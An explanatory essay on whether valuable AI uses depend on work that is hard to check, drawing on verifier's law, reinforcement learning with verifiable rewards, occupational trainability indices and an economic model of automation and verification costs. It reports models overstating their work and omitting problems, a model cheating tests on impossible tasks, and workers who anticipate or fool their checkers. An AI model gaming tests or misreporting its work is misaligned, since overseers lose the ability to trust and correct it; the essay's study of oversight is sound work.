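# Do the most valuable uses of AI depend on the capabilities that are hardest to oversee?

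## The claim, its versions and how to test it

Oversight of AI is people's ability to tell whether an AI system's work is good and safe, and to correct it in time. Some work is easy to check. People can test whether a program returns the right output, and they can run a proof through a proof checker. Other work, such as a ten-year plan or advice to someone in a failing marriage, can satisfy everyone who reads it and still be bad. A common claim in AI safety, and lately in economics, is that AI is safest where people can check its work but most valuable where they cannot. If the claim is true, society has to give up some control over AI to get much of its benefit. If it is false, or true of only a few uses, society can get most of the benefit at modest risk.

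Two office tasks that each take an afternoon can differ greatly in how easy they are to check. In one, a programmer repairs a function that mangles emoji when it cuts text to length. A colleague checks the repair with tests, short programs that feed the function an input and compare the output with the right answer. The tests run in seconds and work for every attempted repair. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers 18 real coding jobs of about this size, which took the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. One of them, a function for cutting text without splitting emoji, came with 26 tests.

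In the other task, a consultant writes a memo advising a firm whether to start selling in Brazil. If the firm goes in, it will know in two or three years how sales went. If it stays out, it will learn almost nothing, because it can't observe the sales it would have made. Losing money in Brazil would not show that the advice was bad, since the firm might have been unlucky. The firm can hire a second consultant, but if the two disagree, it still won't know whose advice is better.

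Work is easier to check when someone can tell good from bad more cheaply, quickly and reliably. The coding job is not at the easy extreme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts at METR's 18 jobs. Reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could accept without changes. Even the four that had passed every test needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, mostly to fix inadequate test coverage, missing documentation and untidy formatting. The model is old and the sample small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current AI, but the results do show that a good automatic test can cover only part of what a maintainer wants.

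### Four versions of the claim

At least four different statements pass under the one claim, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

The mildest version of the claim is that the value of an AI use correlates with how hard it is to check. If someone ranked a few hundred uses by value and again by difficulty of checking, the two rankings would roughly agree. Correlations have exceptions, so a single valuable use, whether easy or impossible to check, would neither refute nor establish this version.

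The necessity version makes the stronger claim that people cannot get the most valuable uses without building capabilities that are hard to oversee. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue this for science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They reason that nobody can write out the steps to such a result in advance, so developers can only specify the outcome. To get past new and varied obstacles, the system must choose actions that lead to that outcome and learn new facts and skills as it works. Human direction at each step would slow it badly, and years' worth of labour contains many chances for an irreversible mistake. In a footnote, Barnett and Gillen concede that simple coding is economically useful and can be safe, so their argument covers only the most ambitious work. It also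 concerns how the system behaves more than what it produces. Their list of comparable projects includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a proof checker can confirm a proof line by line, however strange the process that found it.

A third version, the residue version, comes from economics and holds that as AI makes checkable work cheap, the remaining value lies in work that is hard to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, and concludes that earnings move towards whatever people still cannot measure and towards those who can vouch for results. Slides for a California town hall in July 2026, *What AI agents change about work* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), make the same claim: "Non-measurable tasks is where value remains". Value here means what sellers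 can charge, so this version could be true even if most of AI's benefit to the public came from checkable work. When the price of good software falls towards zero, for example, programmers may earn less from it while everyone who uses software gains.

The danger version is that failures do more damage where checks are weak. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Runaway Risk Zone" of work that is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, where firms still gain by deploying AI unchecked. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from daily use that models often overstate what they have done, leave out problems and stop before the job is finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that the behaviour would shrink greatly within a year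 on tasks like his own, but expected it to persist where experts disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it. This is one researcher's experience, mainly with two models and on unusually hard jobs, and it is better evidence of how often bad work slips through than of how much harm follows.

A reader can accept the danger version and reject the correlation. If most valuable uses had good checks, and a few uses without them did most of the damage, society could give up those few without losing much of AI's value.

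### What makes work hard to check

Often there is no agreed standard. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call a task crisp when experts reliably agree on the right answer and fuzzy when reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone isn't necessarily a great obstacle, since nearly everyone can recognize a picture of a bus even though few could define what makes it one.

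Feedback delay, the time between finishing a piece of work and learning whether it was good, is a separate obstacle. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. Waiting can sometimes make up for a missing standard. A document on company culture is hard to score, but its effects may eventually show up in profit, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out. Profit can be measured, but the result arrives late and also reflects everything else that affected the firm.

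Checking can also be too expensive when there are many things to check. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a dangerous action by an AI would almost certainly be noticed if a project spent its entire budget examining it, but could well be missed with the small amount of money available for each action. Other checks are too dangerous to run, as when the only conclusive test of a powerful system would be to release it.

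Human judgment can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks where this happens. Their example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed must carry light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 helped correct this belief, which polling more physicists would not have done. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are testable. Bowkis and colleagues note that fields such as psychology, where tests are less conclusive, correct themselves less well.

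The last difficulty is that the worker may be able to influence or anticipate the checker. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Karnofsky also uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old heir to a trillion-dollar company must choose a chief executive by interview. Honest candidates, flatterers and thieves all know what the child wants to hear, so the interview may not distinguish them. Unlike the length of a drug trial, this difficulty grows with the worker's ability.

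The Brazil memo has most of these problems at once. Which one dominates in a given case matters because they have different remedies. More money buys more checks where cost is the problem, but it does little about a three-year wait and may do nothing about an error that every reviewer shares.

### One output, a training signal, a measured capability

How good a check must be depends on its purpose. A client deciding whether to act on one memo can spend a week checking it and call former customers. Training needs a score for each of a very large number of attempts, and those scores must stay accurate while training pushes the model towards whatever raises them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this pressure concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A check that works well on ordinary submissions can therefore fail as a training signal.

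Measuring whether a model has a capability falls between the two. A few dozen careful gradings may be enough if the tasks are representative. *Benchmarking real work* suggests, as a rule of thumb, spending about as much on grading a task over its lifetime as it would cost to have a person do it once. If each grading costs 5% of that amount, the budget covers about 20, which is enough to learn something about a model but far too few to train one. Measuring a capability also doesn't show whether a particular output is good. A firm with records of a hundred past market entries could find that a model's advice is usually sound and still not know whether the next memo is.

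### Verifiable rewards and verifier's law

Training requirements bear most directly on the claim because they shape what AI gets good at. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. With a verifiable reward, a reliable automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, computes the score. In one round of this training, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model writes several candidate answers to a question, and a checker attached to the question gives each correct answer a 1 and each incorrect answer a 0. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like those that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely.

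*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the goal of the whole procedure in a formula, which amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verify}(y, y^*)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *y* is the model's answer and *y\** is the reference answer. When answers score 1 or 0, the first term is the share of attempts that pass. The second term, weighted by β, is a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Nothing else about the answer affects the total. The same book lists such checks for mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that can be looked up in a database. It describes one remaining way to fail, which is an answer that passes the check without being right.

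That failure is a form of reward hacking. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given impossible coding tasks. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), says that even sound automatic rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and that subjective work still requires training on human ratings.

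The review also points to a separate difficulty, that successes may be rare. If every attempt scores 0, the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A task can then look uncheckable when the models are just still bad at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a trial in which 12 models from successive years each made three attempts to reproduce an AI safety experiment from 2018. Almost every attempt failed a pass-or-fail test until GPT-5, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. A checker would have found no difference between the earliest models' attempts. This was a single task with a correct answer, so the result is only limited reassurance about the Brazil memo.

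Wei generalises from this kind of training to what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify in his sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
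4. The result of the check tracks real quality closely.
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond right and wrong.

The emoji repair has the first three, most of the fourth and, if one counts the tests passed, some of the fifth. The Brazil memo has none of them. But the properties are not fixed. Wei notes that preparation can supply them: an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests spares people from reading the code. (Whether checking is in general easier than doing is a matter of dispute.)

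His evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones had the first four properties. He also says that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. Success on tests that people chose because they were easy to check cannot show how AI performs on tasks that are harder to check. The mechanism is more persuasive. Fast, accurate scores allow many adjustments to the model, each carrying a lot of information.

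Andrej Karpathy takes much the same view in *Verifiability*, where he argues that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Models improve quickly at tasks that meet these three conditions, he writes, but lag at creative and strategic work, where they have to rely on imitation or on generalisation, which means applying what they learned on some tasks to tasks they were not trained on. The weak point in any forecast from verifier's law is how far models generalise. If practice on proofs and programs also makes them better at strategy, the lag there will be short.

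### Value now and value later

If AI improves first at tasks that are easy to check, it will probably earn revenue there first too, so realised value needs to be separated from potential value. Realised value is what a use is worth to people now, as shown by revenue, usage or measured benefit. Potential value is what it would be worth if AI did it well and people could trust it to do so. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted systems were concentrated in chat, images and short stretches of code, where people can verify the output in seconds. Chat only partly fits this description, because a user can quickly tell whether a reply is pleasant and relevant, but often not whether it is true.

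The usual examples of potential value are more ambitious. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, quotes a podcast interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he had little doubt about coding. His remaining uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

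Both kinds of evidence can mislead. We would expect most revenue to come from checkable uses whether or not other uses could be worth more, so this pattern cannot refute a claim about potential value. Potential value is always an estimate, and a defender of the claim can make it as large as they need. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to state which kind of evidence they are using and, for potential value, where the estimate comes from.

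### Christiano's worry about measurable goals

The worry is older than training on verifiable rewards. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning increases people's ability to get what they can measure. Trial and error works well when results can be scored quickly. A campaign can try a thousand ways of persuading a voter and keep those that work, but it has no quick way to score whether it helped the voter work out what is true. Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue. In Christiano's account, machine learning widens the gap until systems that optimize proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about, influence society's direction more than human deliberation does. Karpathy's list of readily trainable goals includes one such proxy, the time people spend watching videos.

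In the discussion below the essay, Christiano explained how things could go wrong even if developers were not careless. They might train an AI to bring about futures that look acceptable on video, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because no human would understand the situation well enough to see the problem. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that such a halfway state would not last. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the period might look brief from outside, and said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

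The disagreement is about whether AI that is good at hitting targets also helps people set better ones. If it does, the gap between what is measured and what people want may narrow by itself. Either way, the argument supports the danger version more than the others, because Christiano said that optimising the measurable uses of AI can crowd out what people wanted from them, not that the valuable uses are mostly uncheckable.

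### Choosing cases fairly

People who look for examples of hard-to-check work naturally pick impressive ones, such as Mars missions, gene editing and great novels, which make the claim look obvious whether or not it is true. To test whether value and difficulty of checking are correlated, a sample also needs work that is hard to check and worth little, such as horoscopes and mission statements, and work that is checkable and worth a great deal, such as a correct proof or a working payments system.

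It is just as easy to make the opposite error by sampling uses of AI from benchmarks. Tasks that are hard to grade seldom get into benchmarks, so the sample will consist mostly of uses that are easy to check. In *how close is ai to taking my job*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares favoring easily graded tasks to searching under the streetlight. According to *benchmarking real work*, this selection also means that scores may overstate what models can do on long projects.

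Four questions apply to any use, whichever way it was chosen:

- What is it worth, now and potentially?
- What does the check cost, and how long does the answer take?
- What happens when the check is weak?
- Is there a workaround that keeps the value?

The Brazil memo may be worth a great deal, or nothing if the directors had already made up their minds. Checking its advice takes years and yields one noisy result. If the firm instead rewards memos that its directors like, it will get memos written to please them, whether from a consultant or a model. The firm can partly work around this by asking for pieces that someone can check, such as the size of the market and rivals' prices, and by opening in one city before committing to the country. A pilot gives results in months, but it will not show how competitors respond to a full launch, which may be the part of the advice the firm most needed.

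## Whether better-paid work is harder to check

If valuable work is usually hard to check, jobs that are harder to check should tend to pay more. For example, a chief executive earns many times as much as a payroll clerk, and the executive's work is much harder to judge. Because a single pair of jobs can be picked to fit the pattern, a fairer test would include every occupation in a country. Two recent indices make a rough version of that test possible for the United States.

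### How feasible it is to train AI on each task

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The score, called the RL Feasibility Index, rates how feasible it would be to build a setting in which a model could practise the task by reinforcement learning. The index measures how trainable a task is, which isn't quite the same as how easy it is to check, but by verifier's law the two should go together.

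A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the tasks using written criteria. Given a job title and a task description, it first judged whether someone could do the task mainly by digital means. The 43.9% of tasks that couldn't be done this way, such as laying a floor, scored zero. The model then rated each remaining task on eight dimensions, using whole numbers from 1 to 10 and writing a reason before each number.

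The table gives illustrative scores on the eight dimensions for two tasks, working out a firm's overtime pay and writing the memo on whether to start selling in Brazil. The last column gives the model's actual averages for tasks that passed the gate.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Overtime pay | Brazil memo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the work is right | 9 | 2 | 5.2 |
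| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 9 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information exists in digital form | 9 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Variability | Each instance looks much like the last | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance come quickly and in detail | 9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Tool access | A model can work through text or code, without clicking through screens | 7 | 8 | 6.6 |
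| Tangibility | The work leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 9 | 7 | 6.6 |

The index takes the plain average of the eight scores, written S̄ with a subscript for the task, and stretches it so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100:

$$RL_i = \frac{\bar{S}_i - 1}{9} \times 100$$

The overtime task's average of 8.375 converts to a score of 81.9, and the memo's average of 3.5 converts to 27.8. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on the tasks that matter most to the job. Payroll and timekeeping clerks score 75.2.

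Nearly two thirds of the memo's points above the minimum come from the last two rows. The memo is text, so a model can easily write it and a reader can easily inspect it, but neither fact helps anyone tell whether its advice is right. Because the dimensions count equally, a task that scored 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would still get 87.5. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be checked but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not checked. That argument supports using the lowest score better than it supports taking an average. Such lopsided tasks seem to be rare, though. The dimensions mostly rise and fall together, and a single common factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores. The main exception is tool access, which is almost unrelated to verification.

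### Pay and seniority

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared the index with pay using data from Revelio Labs, a firm that compiles public professional profiles. The average score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. Lower scores suggest work that is harder to check, so these averages don't show checking getting steadily harder as pay rises. Even the highest-paid work looks easier to train on than the lowest-paid.

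The drop is clearer by seniority. Scores rise from entry-level jobs to the middle ranks, then fall to 34.2 for executives, the lowest of any rank. At a given level of seniority, mean salary has no significant link with the index. Among positions held in October 2022, an occupation paying 2.7 times as much as another at the same level would score about 1.5 points lower, but the uncertainty is larger than that difference.

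The link with salary is fragile. An earlier version of the study, which used an older model as the scorer, got a different result. In that version, the better-paid occupation would score about 12 points higher, and the difference was highly significant. The two other current models that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried do agree closely with Gemini 3.8 Flash about which occupations score high, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training would be, because similar models may make similar mistakes.

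The low scores for executives should also be read with caution. The scoring model received each job title, along with instructions to consider the stakes and expertise that the occupation implies. Preparing reports, for instance, is scored as very trainable for a statistical assistant but much less trainable for a chief sustainability officer. This difference may well be correct, since the officer's reports involve weighing what different groups want. But using job titles also lets the model's general associations with prestigious jobs affect the scores, which would make executive work look harder to check than it is.

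### Separating desk work from physical work

A zero at the physical gate doesn't measure how hard a task is to check. Washing a plate scores zero because a model can't practise it in software, even though anyone can see whether the plate is clean. Many low-paid jobs are manual, so these zeros pull down the scores of low-paid work and may hide a pattern among desk jobs in which scores fall as pay rises.

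Comparing pay with trainability again without the physical tasks, or with the verification score alone, would address this problem, but Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink publish neither comparison. They do report that dropping the physical tasks raises the median occupation's trainability score from 28.9 to 56.4. If the largest gains went to low-paid manual jobs, whose few desk tasks are often simple ones such as filling in a log, the relation between pay and trainability would give more support to the claim that better-paid work is harder to check. When only desk tasks count, chief executives still have unusually low scores, but so do social workers who treat mental illness and addiction, who earn far less.

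The study also sorts occupations by both the new index and an older one from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which estimates how much language models could speed up each task. Among occupations where language models could help a lot, 48 fall below the median for trainability, including microbiologists. People in those 48 occupations earned about $123,000 on average, compared with $99,000 for people in the 399 occupations that rank high on both indices, and were more than twice as likely to be managers. This comparison is the best support for the claim in the data because sorting by the older index removes most manual work.

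However, the group is small, with 5.1 million positions against 70.4 million in the occupations that rank high on both. Multiplying positions by average pay gives the hard-to-train group about 7% of all the pay in the data, and the other group about 80%. The 80% figure somewhat overstates the share that goes to trainable jobs, since an occupation needed only 28.9 points out of 100 to count as above the median. Still, although hard-to-train work pays more per person, much more of the total goes to jobs with a middling mix of tasks. These numbers give little support to the view that most of the economy's valuable desk work is very hard to check.

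### Tacit knowledge and pay

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) appears to give stronger support. Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four properties that theory links to automation. One is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people find hard to put into words, such as an experienced inspector's sense of where to look for faults. The other three are how much trained workers differ in performance, how many digital examples of the task exist, and how much of an advantage the human brain still has over neural networks.

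Each property gets a score from 0 to 2, with 2 for the tasks that are easiest to automate, so a low tacit-knowledge score means that a task depends heavily on knowledge that nobody has written down. These scores fall as wages rise, so better-paid work depends more on such knowledge. Schaal's overall index still mostly rises with wages, because better-paid work scores higher on the other properties. Management, engineering and science rank as the fields most exposed to automation.

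Part of the link between pay and tacit knowledge comes from the way Schaal defined the scale. Schaal instructed the models to give a 0 to tasks that require extensive training, education and seniority, and a 2 to tasks that entry-level workers can do by following clear procedures. Employers pay more for training and seniority almost everywhere, so the scale would link higher pay to tacit knowledge even if better-paid work relied no more on unspoken skill.

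Work that relies on tacit knowledge also isn't necessarily hard to check. A chess player may be unable to explain why a move felt right, but the game still ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Such work is hard to check mainly when only another expert can judge it, using the same tacit knowledge. Schaal's result is therefore most relevant to fields that depend on expert judgment, and has little bearing on fields where outcomes quickly show whether the work was good.

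### What wages leave out

Even if we could measure perfectly how hard work is to check, wages would not directly measure the value of having AI do it. A wage is the price of an hour of human labour, which depends on how many people can do the job, how long they trained, whether they need a licence and how well they bargain.

Hourly wages leave out the quantity of work, which makes the biggest difference to its total value. An hour of mathematics tutoring might cost $40 and an hour of merger advice $800. But far more children could use a tutor than companies could use merger advice, and most of those children's families now buy no tutoring. If AI did both jobs well for almost nothing, tutoring could easily be worth more in total. Wages also leave out work that nobody is paid to do, such as caring for a parent or the checks that a small firm skips because it can't afford them.

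For senior jobs, wages can instead overstate the value of having AI do the work. Boards pay executives partly to have a person they can hold responsible and dismiss, which an AI would not provide even if it were good at strategy. So executives' low index scores don't show that handing their decisions to AI would be worth as much as their salaries suggest.

Pay does measure fairly well how much expensive labour AI might replace. Bouquet (2026) estimates that software built on language models could affect tasks that make up about 52% of the US wage bill but only 42% of employment. Those shares imply that exposed work pays about 50% more than the rest. AI could therefore affect well-paid work disproportionately, whether or not anyone can check that work.

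The link between pay and difficulty of checking may also change as AI spreads. Catalini and colleagues predict that pay for measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, even for tasks that used to require a long education. If it does, data from the 2030s might show a strong link between high pay and difficult checking. That would confirm only the residue version of the claim, in which hard-to-check work remains well paid after AI has lowered pay for the rest.

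### Where people use AI now

Usage reflects realised value more closely than wages do. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray lists summarising text, along with images and code, among the quickly checked uses where adoption has clustered. Summaries don't fit easily in that group, because a reader who hasn't seen the original won't notice what is missing.

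Records of actual use support a broader picture. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite two 2025 studies, one of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and one of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, that both found use concentrated in information work. *Who Delegates to AI?*, a 2026 study, examines instructions that people have posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to equip AI agents for particular tasks. Agents are AI systems that take many steps with little supervision. Most of the writers are technically skilled early adopters, but the tasks cover nearly the full range of US occupations. Posting instructions for a task doesn't show that an agent does it well, or that anyone would pay for the result.

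None of these sources reports revenue by application, so they can show where people try AI but not where it earns the most. Anthropic (2026) illustrates another problem with its labour-market measure, which combines what language models could do in theory with how people use Claude. A teacher can have AI grade homework but not manage a classroom. If grading dominates the usage data, the reason may be that AI can do it at all, rather than that grades are easy to check.

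There is some evidence that the tasks AI is useful for are not always the ones it is easy to train on. Eloundou and colleagues had people and a language model judge which tasks language models could speed up. Across all occupations, the human judgments correlate strongly with the RL Feasibility Index, at 0.85, mostly because manual work scores low on both measures. Among non-physical tasks alone, the correlation is close to zero (−0.10), though it is 0.38 with the language model's judgments. Within desk work, people see plenty of uses for AI on tasks that would be hard to train on, presumably because a draft can save time even when it can't be scored automatically.

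### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* offers a reason why difficult checking might matter more as AI improves. Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

$$c_A = \frac{\mathcal{H}}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

The numerator is how complicated the task is to measure, which is high for business strategy and low for payroll. The denominator is computing power multiplied by available knowledge, both public (*A*) and private to firms. Automation gets cheaper as either computing power or knowledge grows.

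The second is the cost of having a person verify the result:

$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S_{nm}}$$

Here *w* is the expert's pay, the numerator of the fraction is the feedback delay, and the denominator is the expert's stock of experience. An error in this month's pay may come to light on the next payday, perhaps two weeks later, while an error in the Brazil decision takes three years to show. For the same expert, the formula therefore gives a verification cost 78 times as high for the memo. Catalini and colleagues are counting the time during which the expert remains responsible for an undiscovered mistake, not the time spent reading the memo.

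Experienced experts can verify a plan with less work, because they can often foresee how it will turn out, but they also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times the rate, verification costs 50% more.

A firm uses AI for a task when automation costs less than a human worker. It can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than the verification budget, *B*, which is the most anyone would pay to make the task safe. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The numbers below are for a hypothetical economy of 100 tasks.

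| | Checking fits the budget | Checking exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone: 30 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 30 tasks |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone: 20 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks |

AI can do 60 of these tasks cheaply, and people can afford to check 50. The measurability gap is the difference, 10. This understates the problem, because 30 tasks are in the risk zone, meaning they are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The gap is smaller than 30 because it subtracts the 20 tasks in the artisan zone, which people can afford to check but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the gap can be negative while the risk zone still contains work.

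The harm also depends on the volume of work. In the model, the amount of bad work that goes undetected is the share of AI work that departs from what people wanted, times the share that goes unverified, times the total amount of AI work. If 10% of the work departs from what people wanted and 40% goes unverified, 1,000 tasks leave 40 undetected failures and 10,000 tasks leave 400, even though the AI is no worse. This supports the danger version of the claim without any assumption about which tasks are most valuable.

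Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Computing power and recorded knowledge keep growing, but checking depends on experienced people, and automation removes the junior work that gives people experience. In the simplest form of the model, the long-run stock of experience equals the time people spend practising divided by the rate at which their skill fades. If practice falls by half and pay stays the same, each check eventually costs twice as much. Experts also make the problem worse by doing their jobs, because their corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

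As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Catalini and colleagues also assumed their model's cost curves rather than estimating them from data, and they point out that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

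### Valuable work can pay for more checking

The model supports the correlation less than it first appears to, because of how it treats the verification budget. Catalini and colleagues describe this budget both as willingness to pay for safety and as the economic value of the task. On either reading, a more valuable task should have a larger budget. But in their equations the budget, *B*, is a single number that applies to every task, so a task that is expensive to check lands in the risk zone regardless of what it is worth.

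Suppose instead that a firm will spend up to a fifth of a task's value on checking it. Processing a complicated invoice correctly is worth 50 dollars, and a check costs 5. Good advice on Brazil is worth a million dollars, and a useful check, with a second consultancy and a small trial in one city, costs 100,000. The second check costs 20,000 times as much as the first, but each costs a tenth of its task's value, so the firm will pay for both.

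The memo would leave the safe zone only if its check cost more than 200,000 dollars. The claim therefore needs checking costs to outgrow value. If the cost of checking is *C*, the value is *V*, and *C* grows in proportion to *V* raised to some power ε, then the share of the value that checking uses up is

$$\frac{C}{V} = k\,V^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

where *k* is a constant. When ε is above 1, the share rises with value, and beyond some point the most valuable work becomes too expensive to check. When ε is below 1, the most valuable work is the easiest to afford to check, even though the bill is larger. Neither wages nor the trainability index tells us what ε is.

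The cost of checking work could rise faster or slower than its value. Ambitious projects tend to take longer to show results and to have fewer precedents, which pushes checking costs up faster than value. But people often need to check a valuable result only once. A drug trial costs much the same whether ten thousand or ten million patients will take the drug, and one careful review of widely used software protects everyone who runs it. The answer probably varies with the kind of use, and a single figure for the economy would hide that variation.

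The formula also leaves out that some checks can't be done in time at any price. The firm can't pay to find out by Friday how its rivals would react to a national launch. Catalini and colleagues call such cases a "structural blind spot", where delays are so long that no budget would make verification feasible. They list corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital among the fields where checking is too expensive in practice. But investors already put money into venture funds, although they can't verify each decision. They spread their money over many companies and judge the manager by the whole portfolio. This gives them some control over the process, even though any single loss could be due to a mistake or bad luck.

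How much a firm checks an AI system's work depends as much on who bears the losses from failure as on the value of the task. If the firm keeps the gains while its customers or the public suffer most of the harm, it will spend too little on checking, even where checking is affordable. The model predicts more expert review in medicine, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the provider, and liability rules can increase spending on review in other fields. A task may therefore be in the risk zone because the law leaves the cost of failure with someone other than the provider, and the law is easier to change than a three-year delay.

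### Whether human time limits checking

The model's most important assumption is that human time limits verification. Tom Cunningham (2025) gives a reason to doubt this in *LLM verification*, arguing that language models make checking easier as well as production. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with checklists of the properties that several language models have verified. A checklist could confirm, for example, that a tax return meets each relevant rule or that a legal memo's citations are accurate. Cunningham also suggests that language models may be better at reviewing work than producing it, in which case checking could become easier at a faster rate than production does.

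Cheaper checking also makes it more valuable to produce ideas cheaply. Cunningham sketches this with a standard model of search, in which someone has several ideas and must pay to learn what each is worth. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worthless, so testing it brings in $100 on average. If a test costs $200, nobody will run it, and a thousand more ideas add no value. If a test costs $20, it is profitable to keep testing until one idea succeeds, which costs about $2,000 on average. An AI that produces many ideas then becomes valuable because another AI can test them cheaply.

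Catalini and colleagues published their paper two months after Cunningham's essay. The paper doesn't respond to the essay, but it does consider using AI to check AI. In an extension to the model, the cost of verification is the lower of what a human expert costs and what a machine check costs, and the machine check gets cheaper with computing power. In theory, this makes more and more tasks verifiable. But they object that the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may have the same blind spots. Murray reports that Catalini calls the result a false sense of confidence.

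Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of payslips, and an AI checker misses one mistake in ten. If the two fail independently, 1% of payslips go out wrong. But if the checker learned from the same data and misreads the same overtime rule, it might miss seven mistakes in ten. Then 7% go out wrong, while a manager who assumes independence still expects 1%. Catalini and colleagues represent this effect with a penalty, which they assume is much greater than one but don't measure. The size of the penalty determines whether machine checking mostly works or mostly gives managers false confidence.

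The penalty should be small where the check relies on something outside the models. A language model's misconceptions don't affect a proof checker, and a program that compares a citation with a database of court rulings will find an invented case however plausible it sounds. Catalini and colleagues accept that this makes proofs and protein structures safe to automate, so they and Cunningham largely agree about this kind of work.

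The way the model classifies activities may also overstate how decisive human time is. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a programmer's inspection, Catalini and colleagues count it as machine work instead of human verification. Human verification is therefore, by definition, the checking that nobody has automated. The model then multiplies the human and machine contributions, so production stops if the human contribution falls to zero. Under these assumptions, human checking stays essential even if machines take over 99% of what people now call checking.

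The opposing view has a limit, which follows from a distinction Cunningham drew in an earlier essay. He separated a document's internal properties, for which human judgment is the final standard, from its external ones, which have to be checked against the world. Models can easily imitate human judgment, so they can be used to check whether a text is readable or a joke is funny, but they can't easily determine whether a new treatment works. Cunningham expects reputation to matter less for internal properties and more for external ones. Catalini and colleagues similarly predict that people who can vouch for results will become more valuable.

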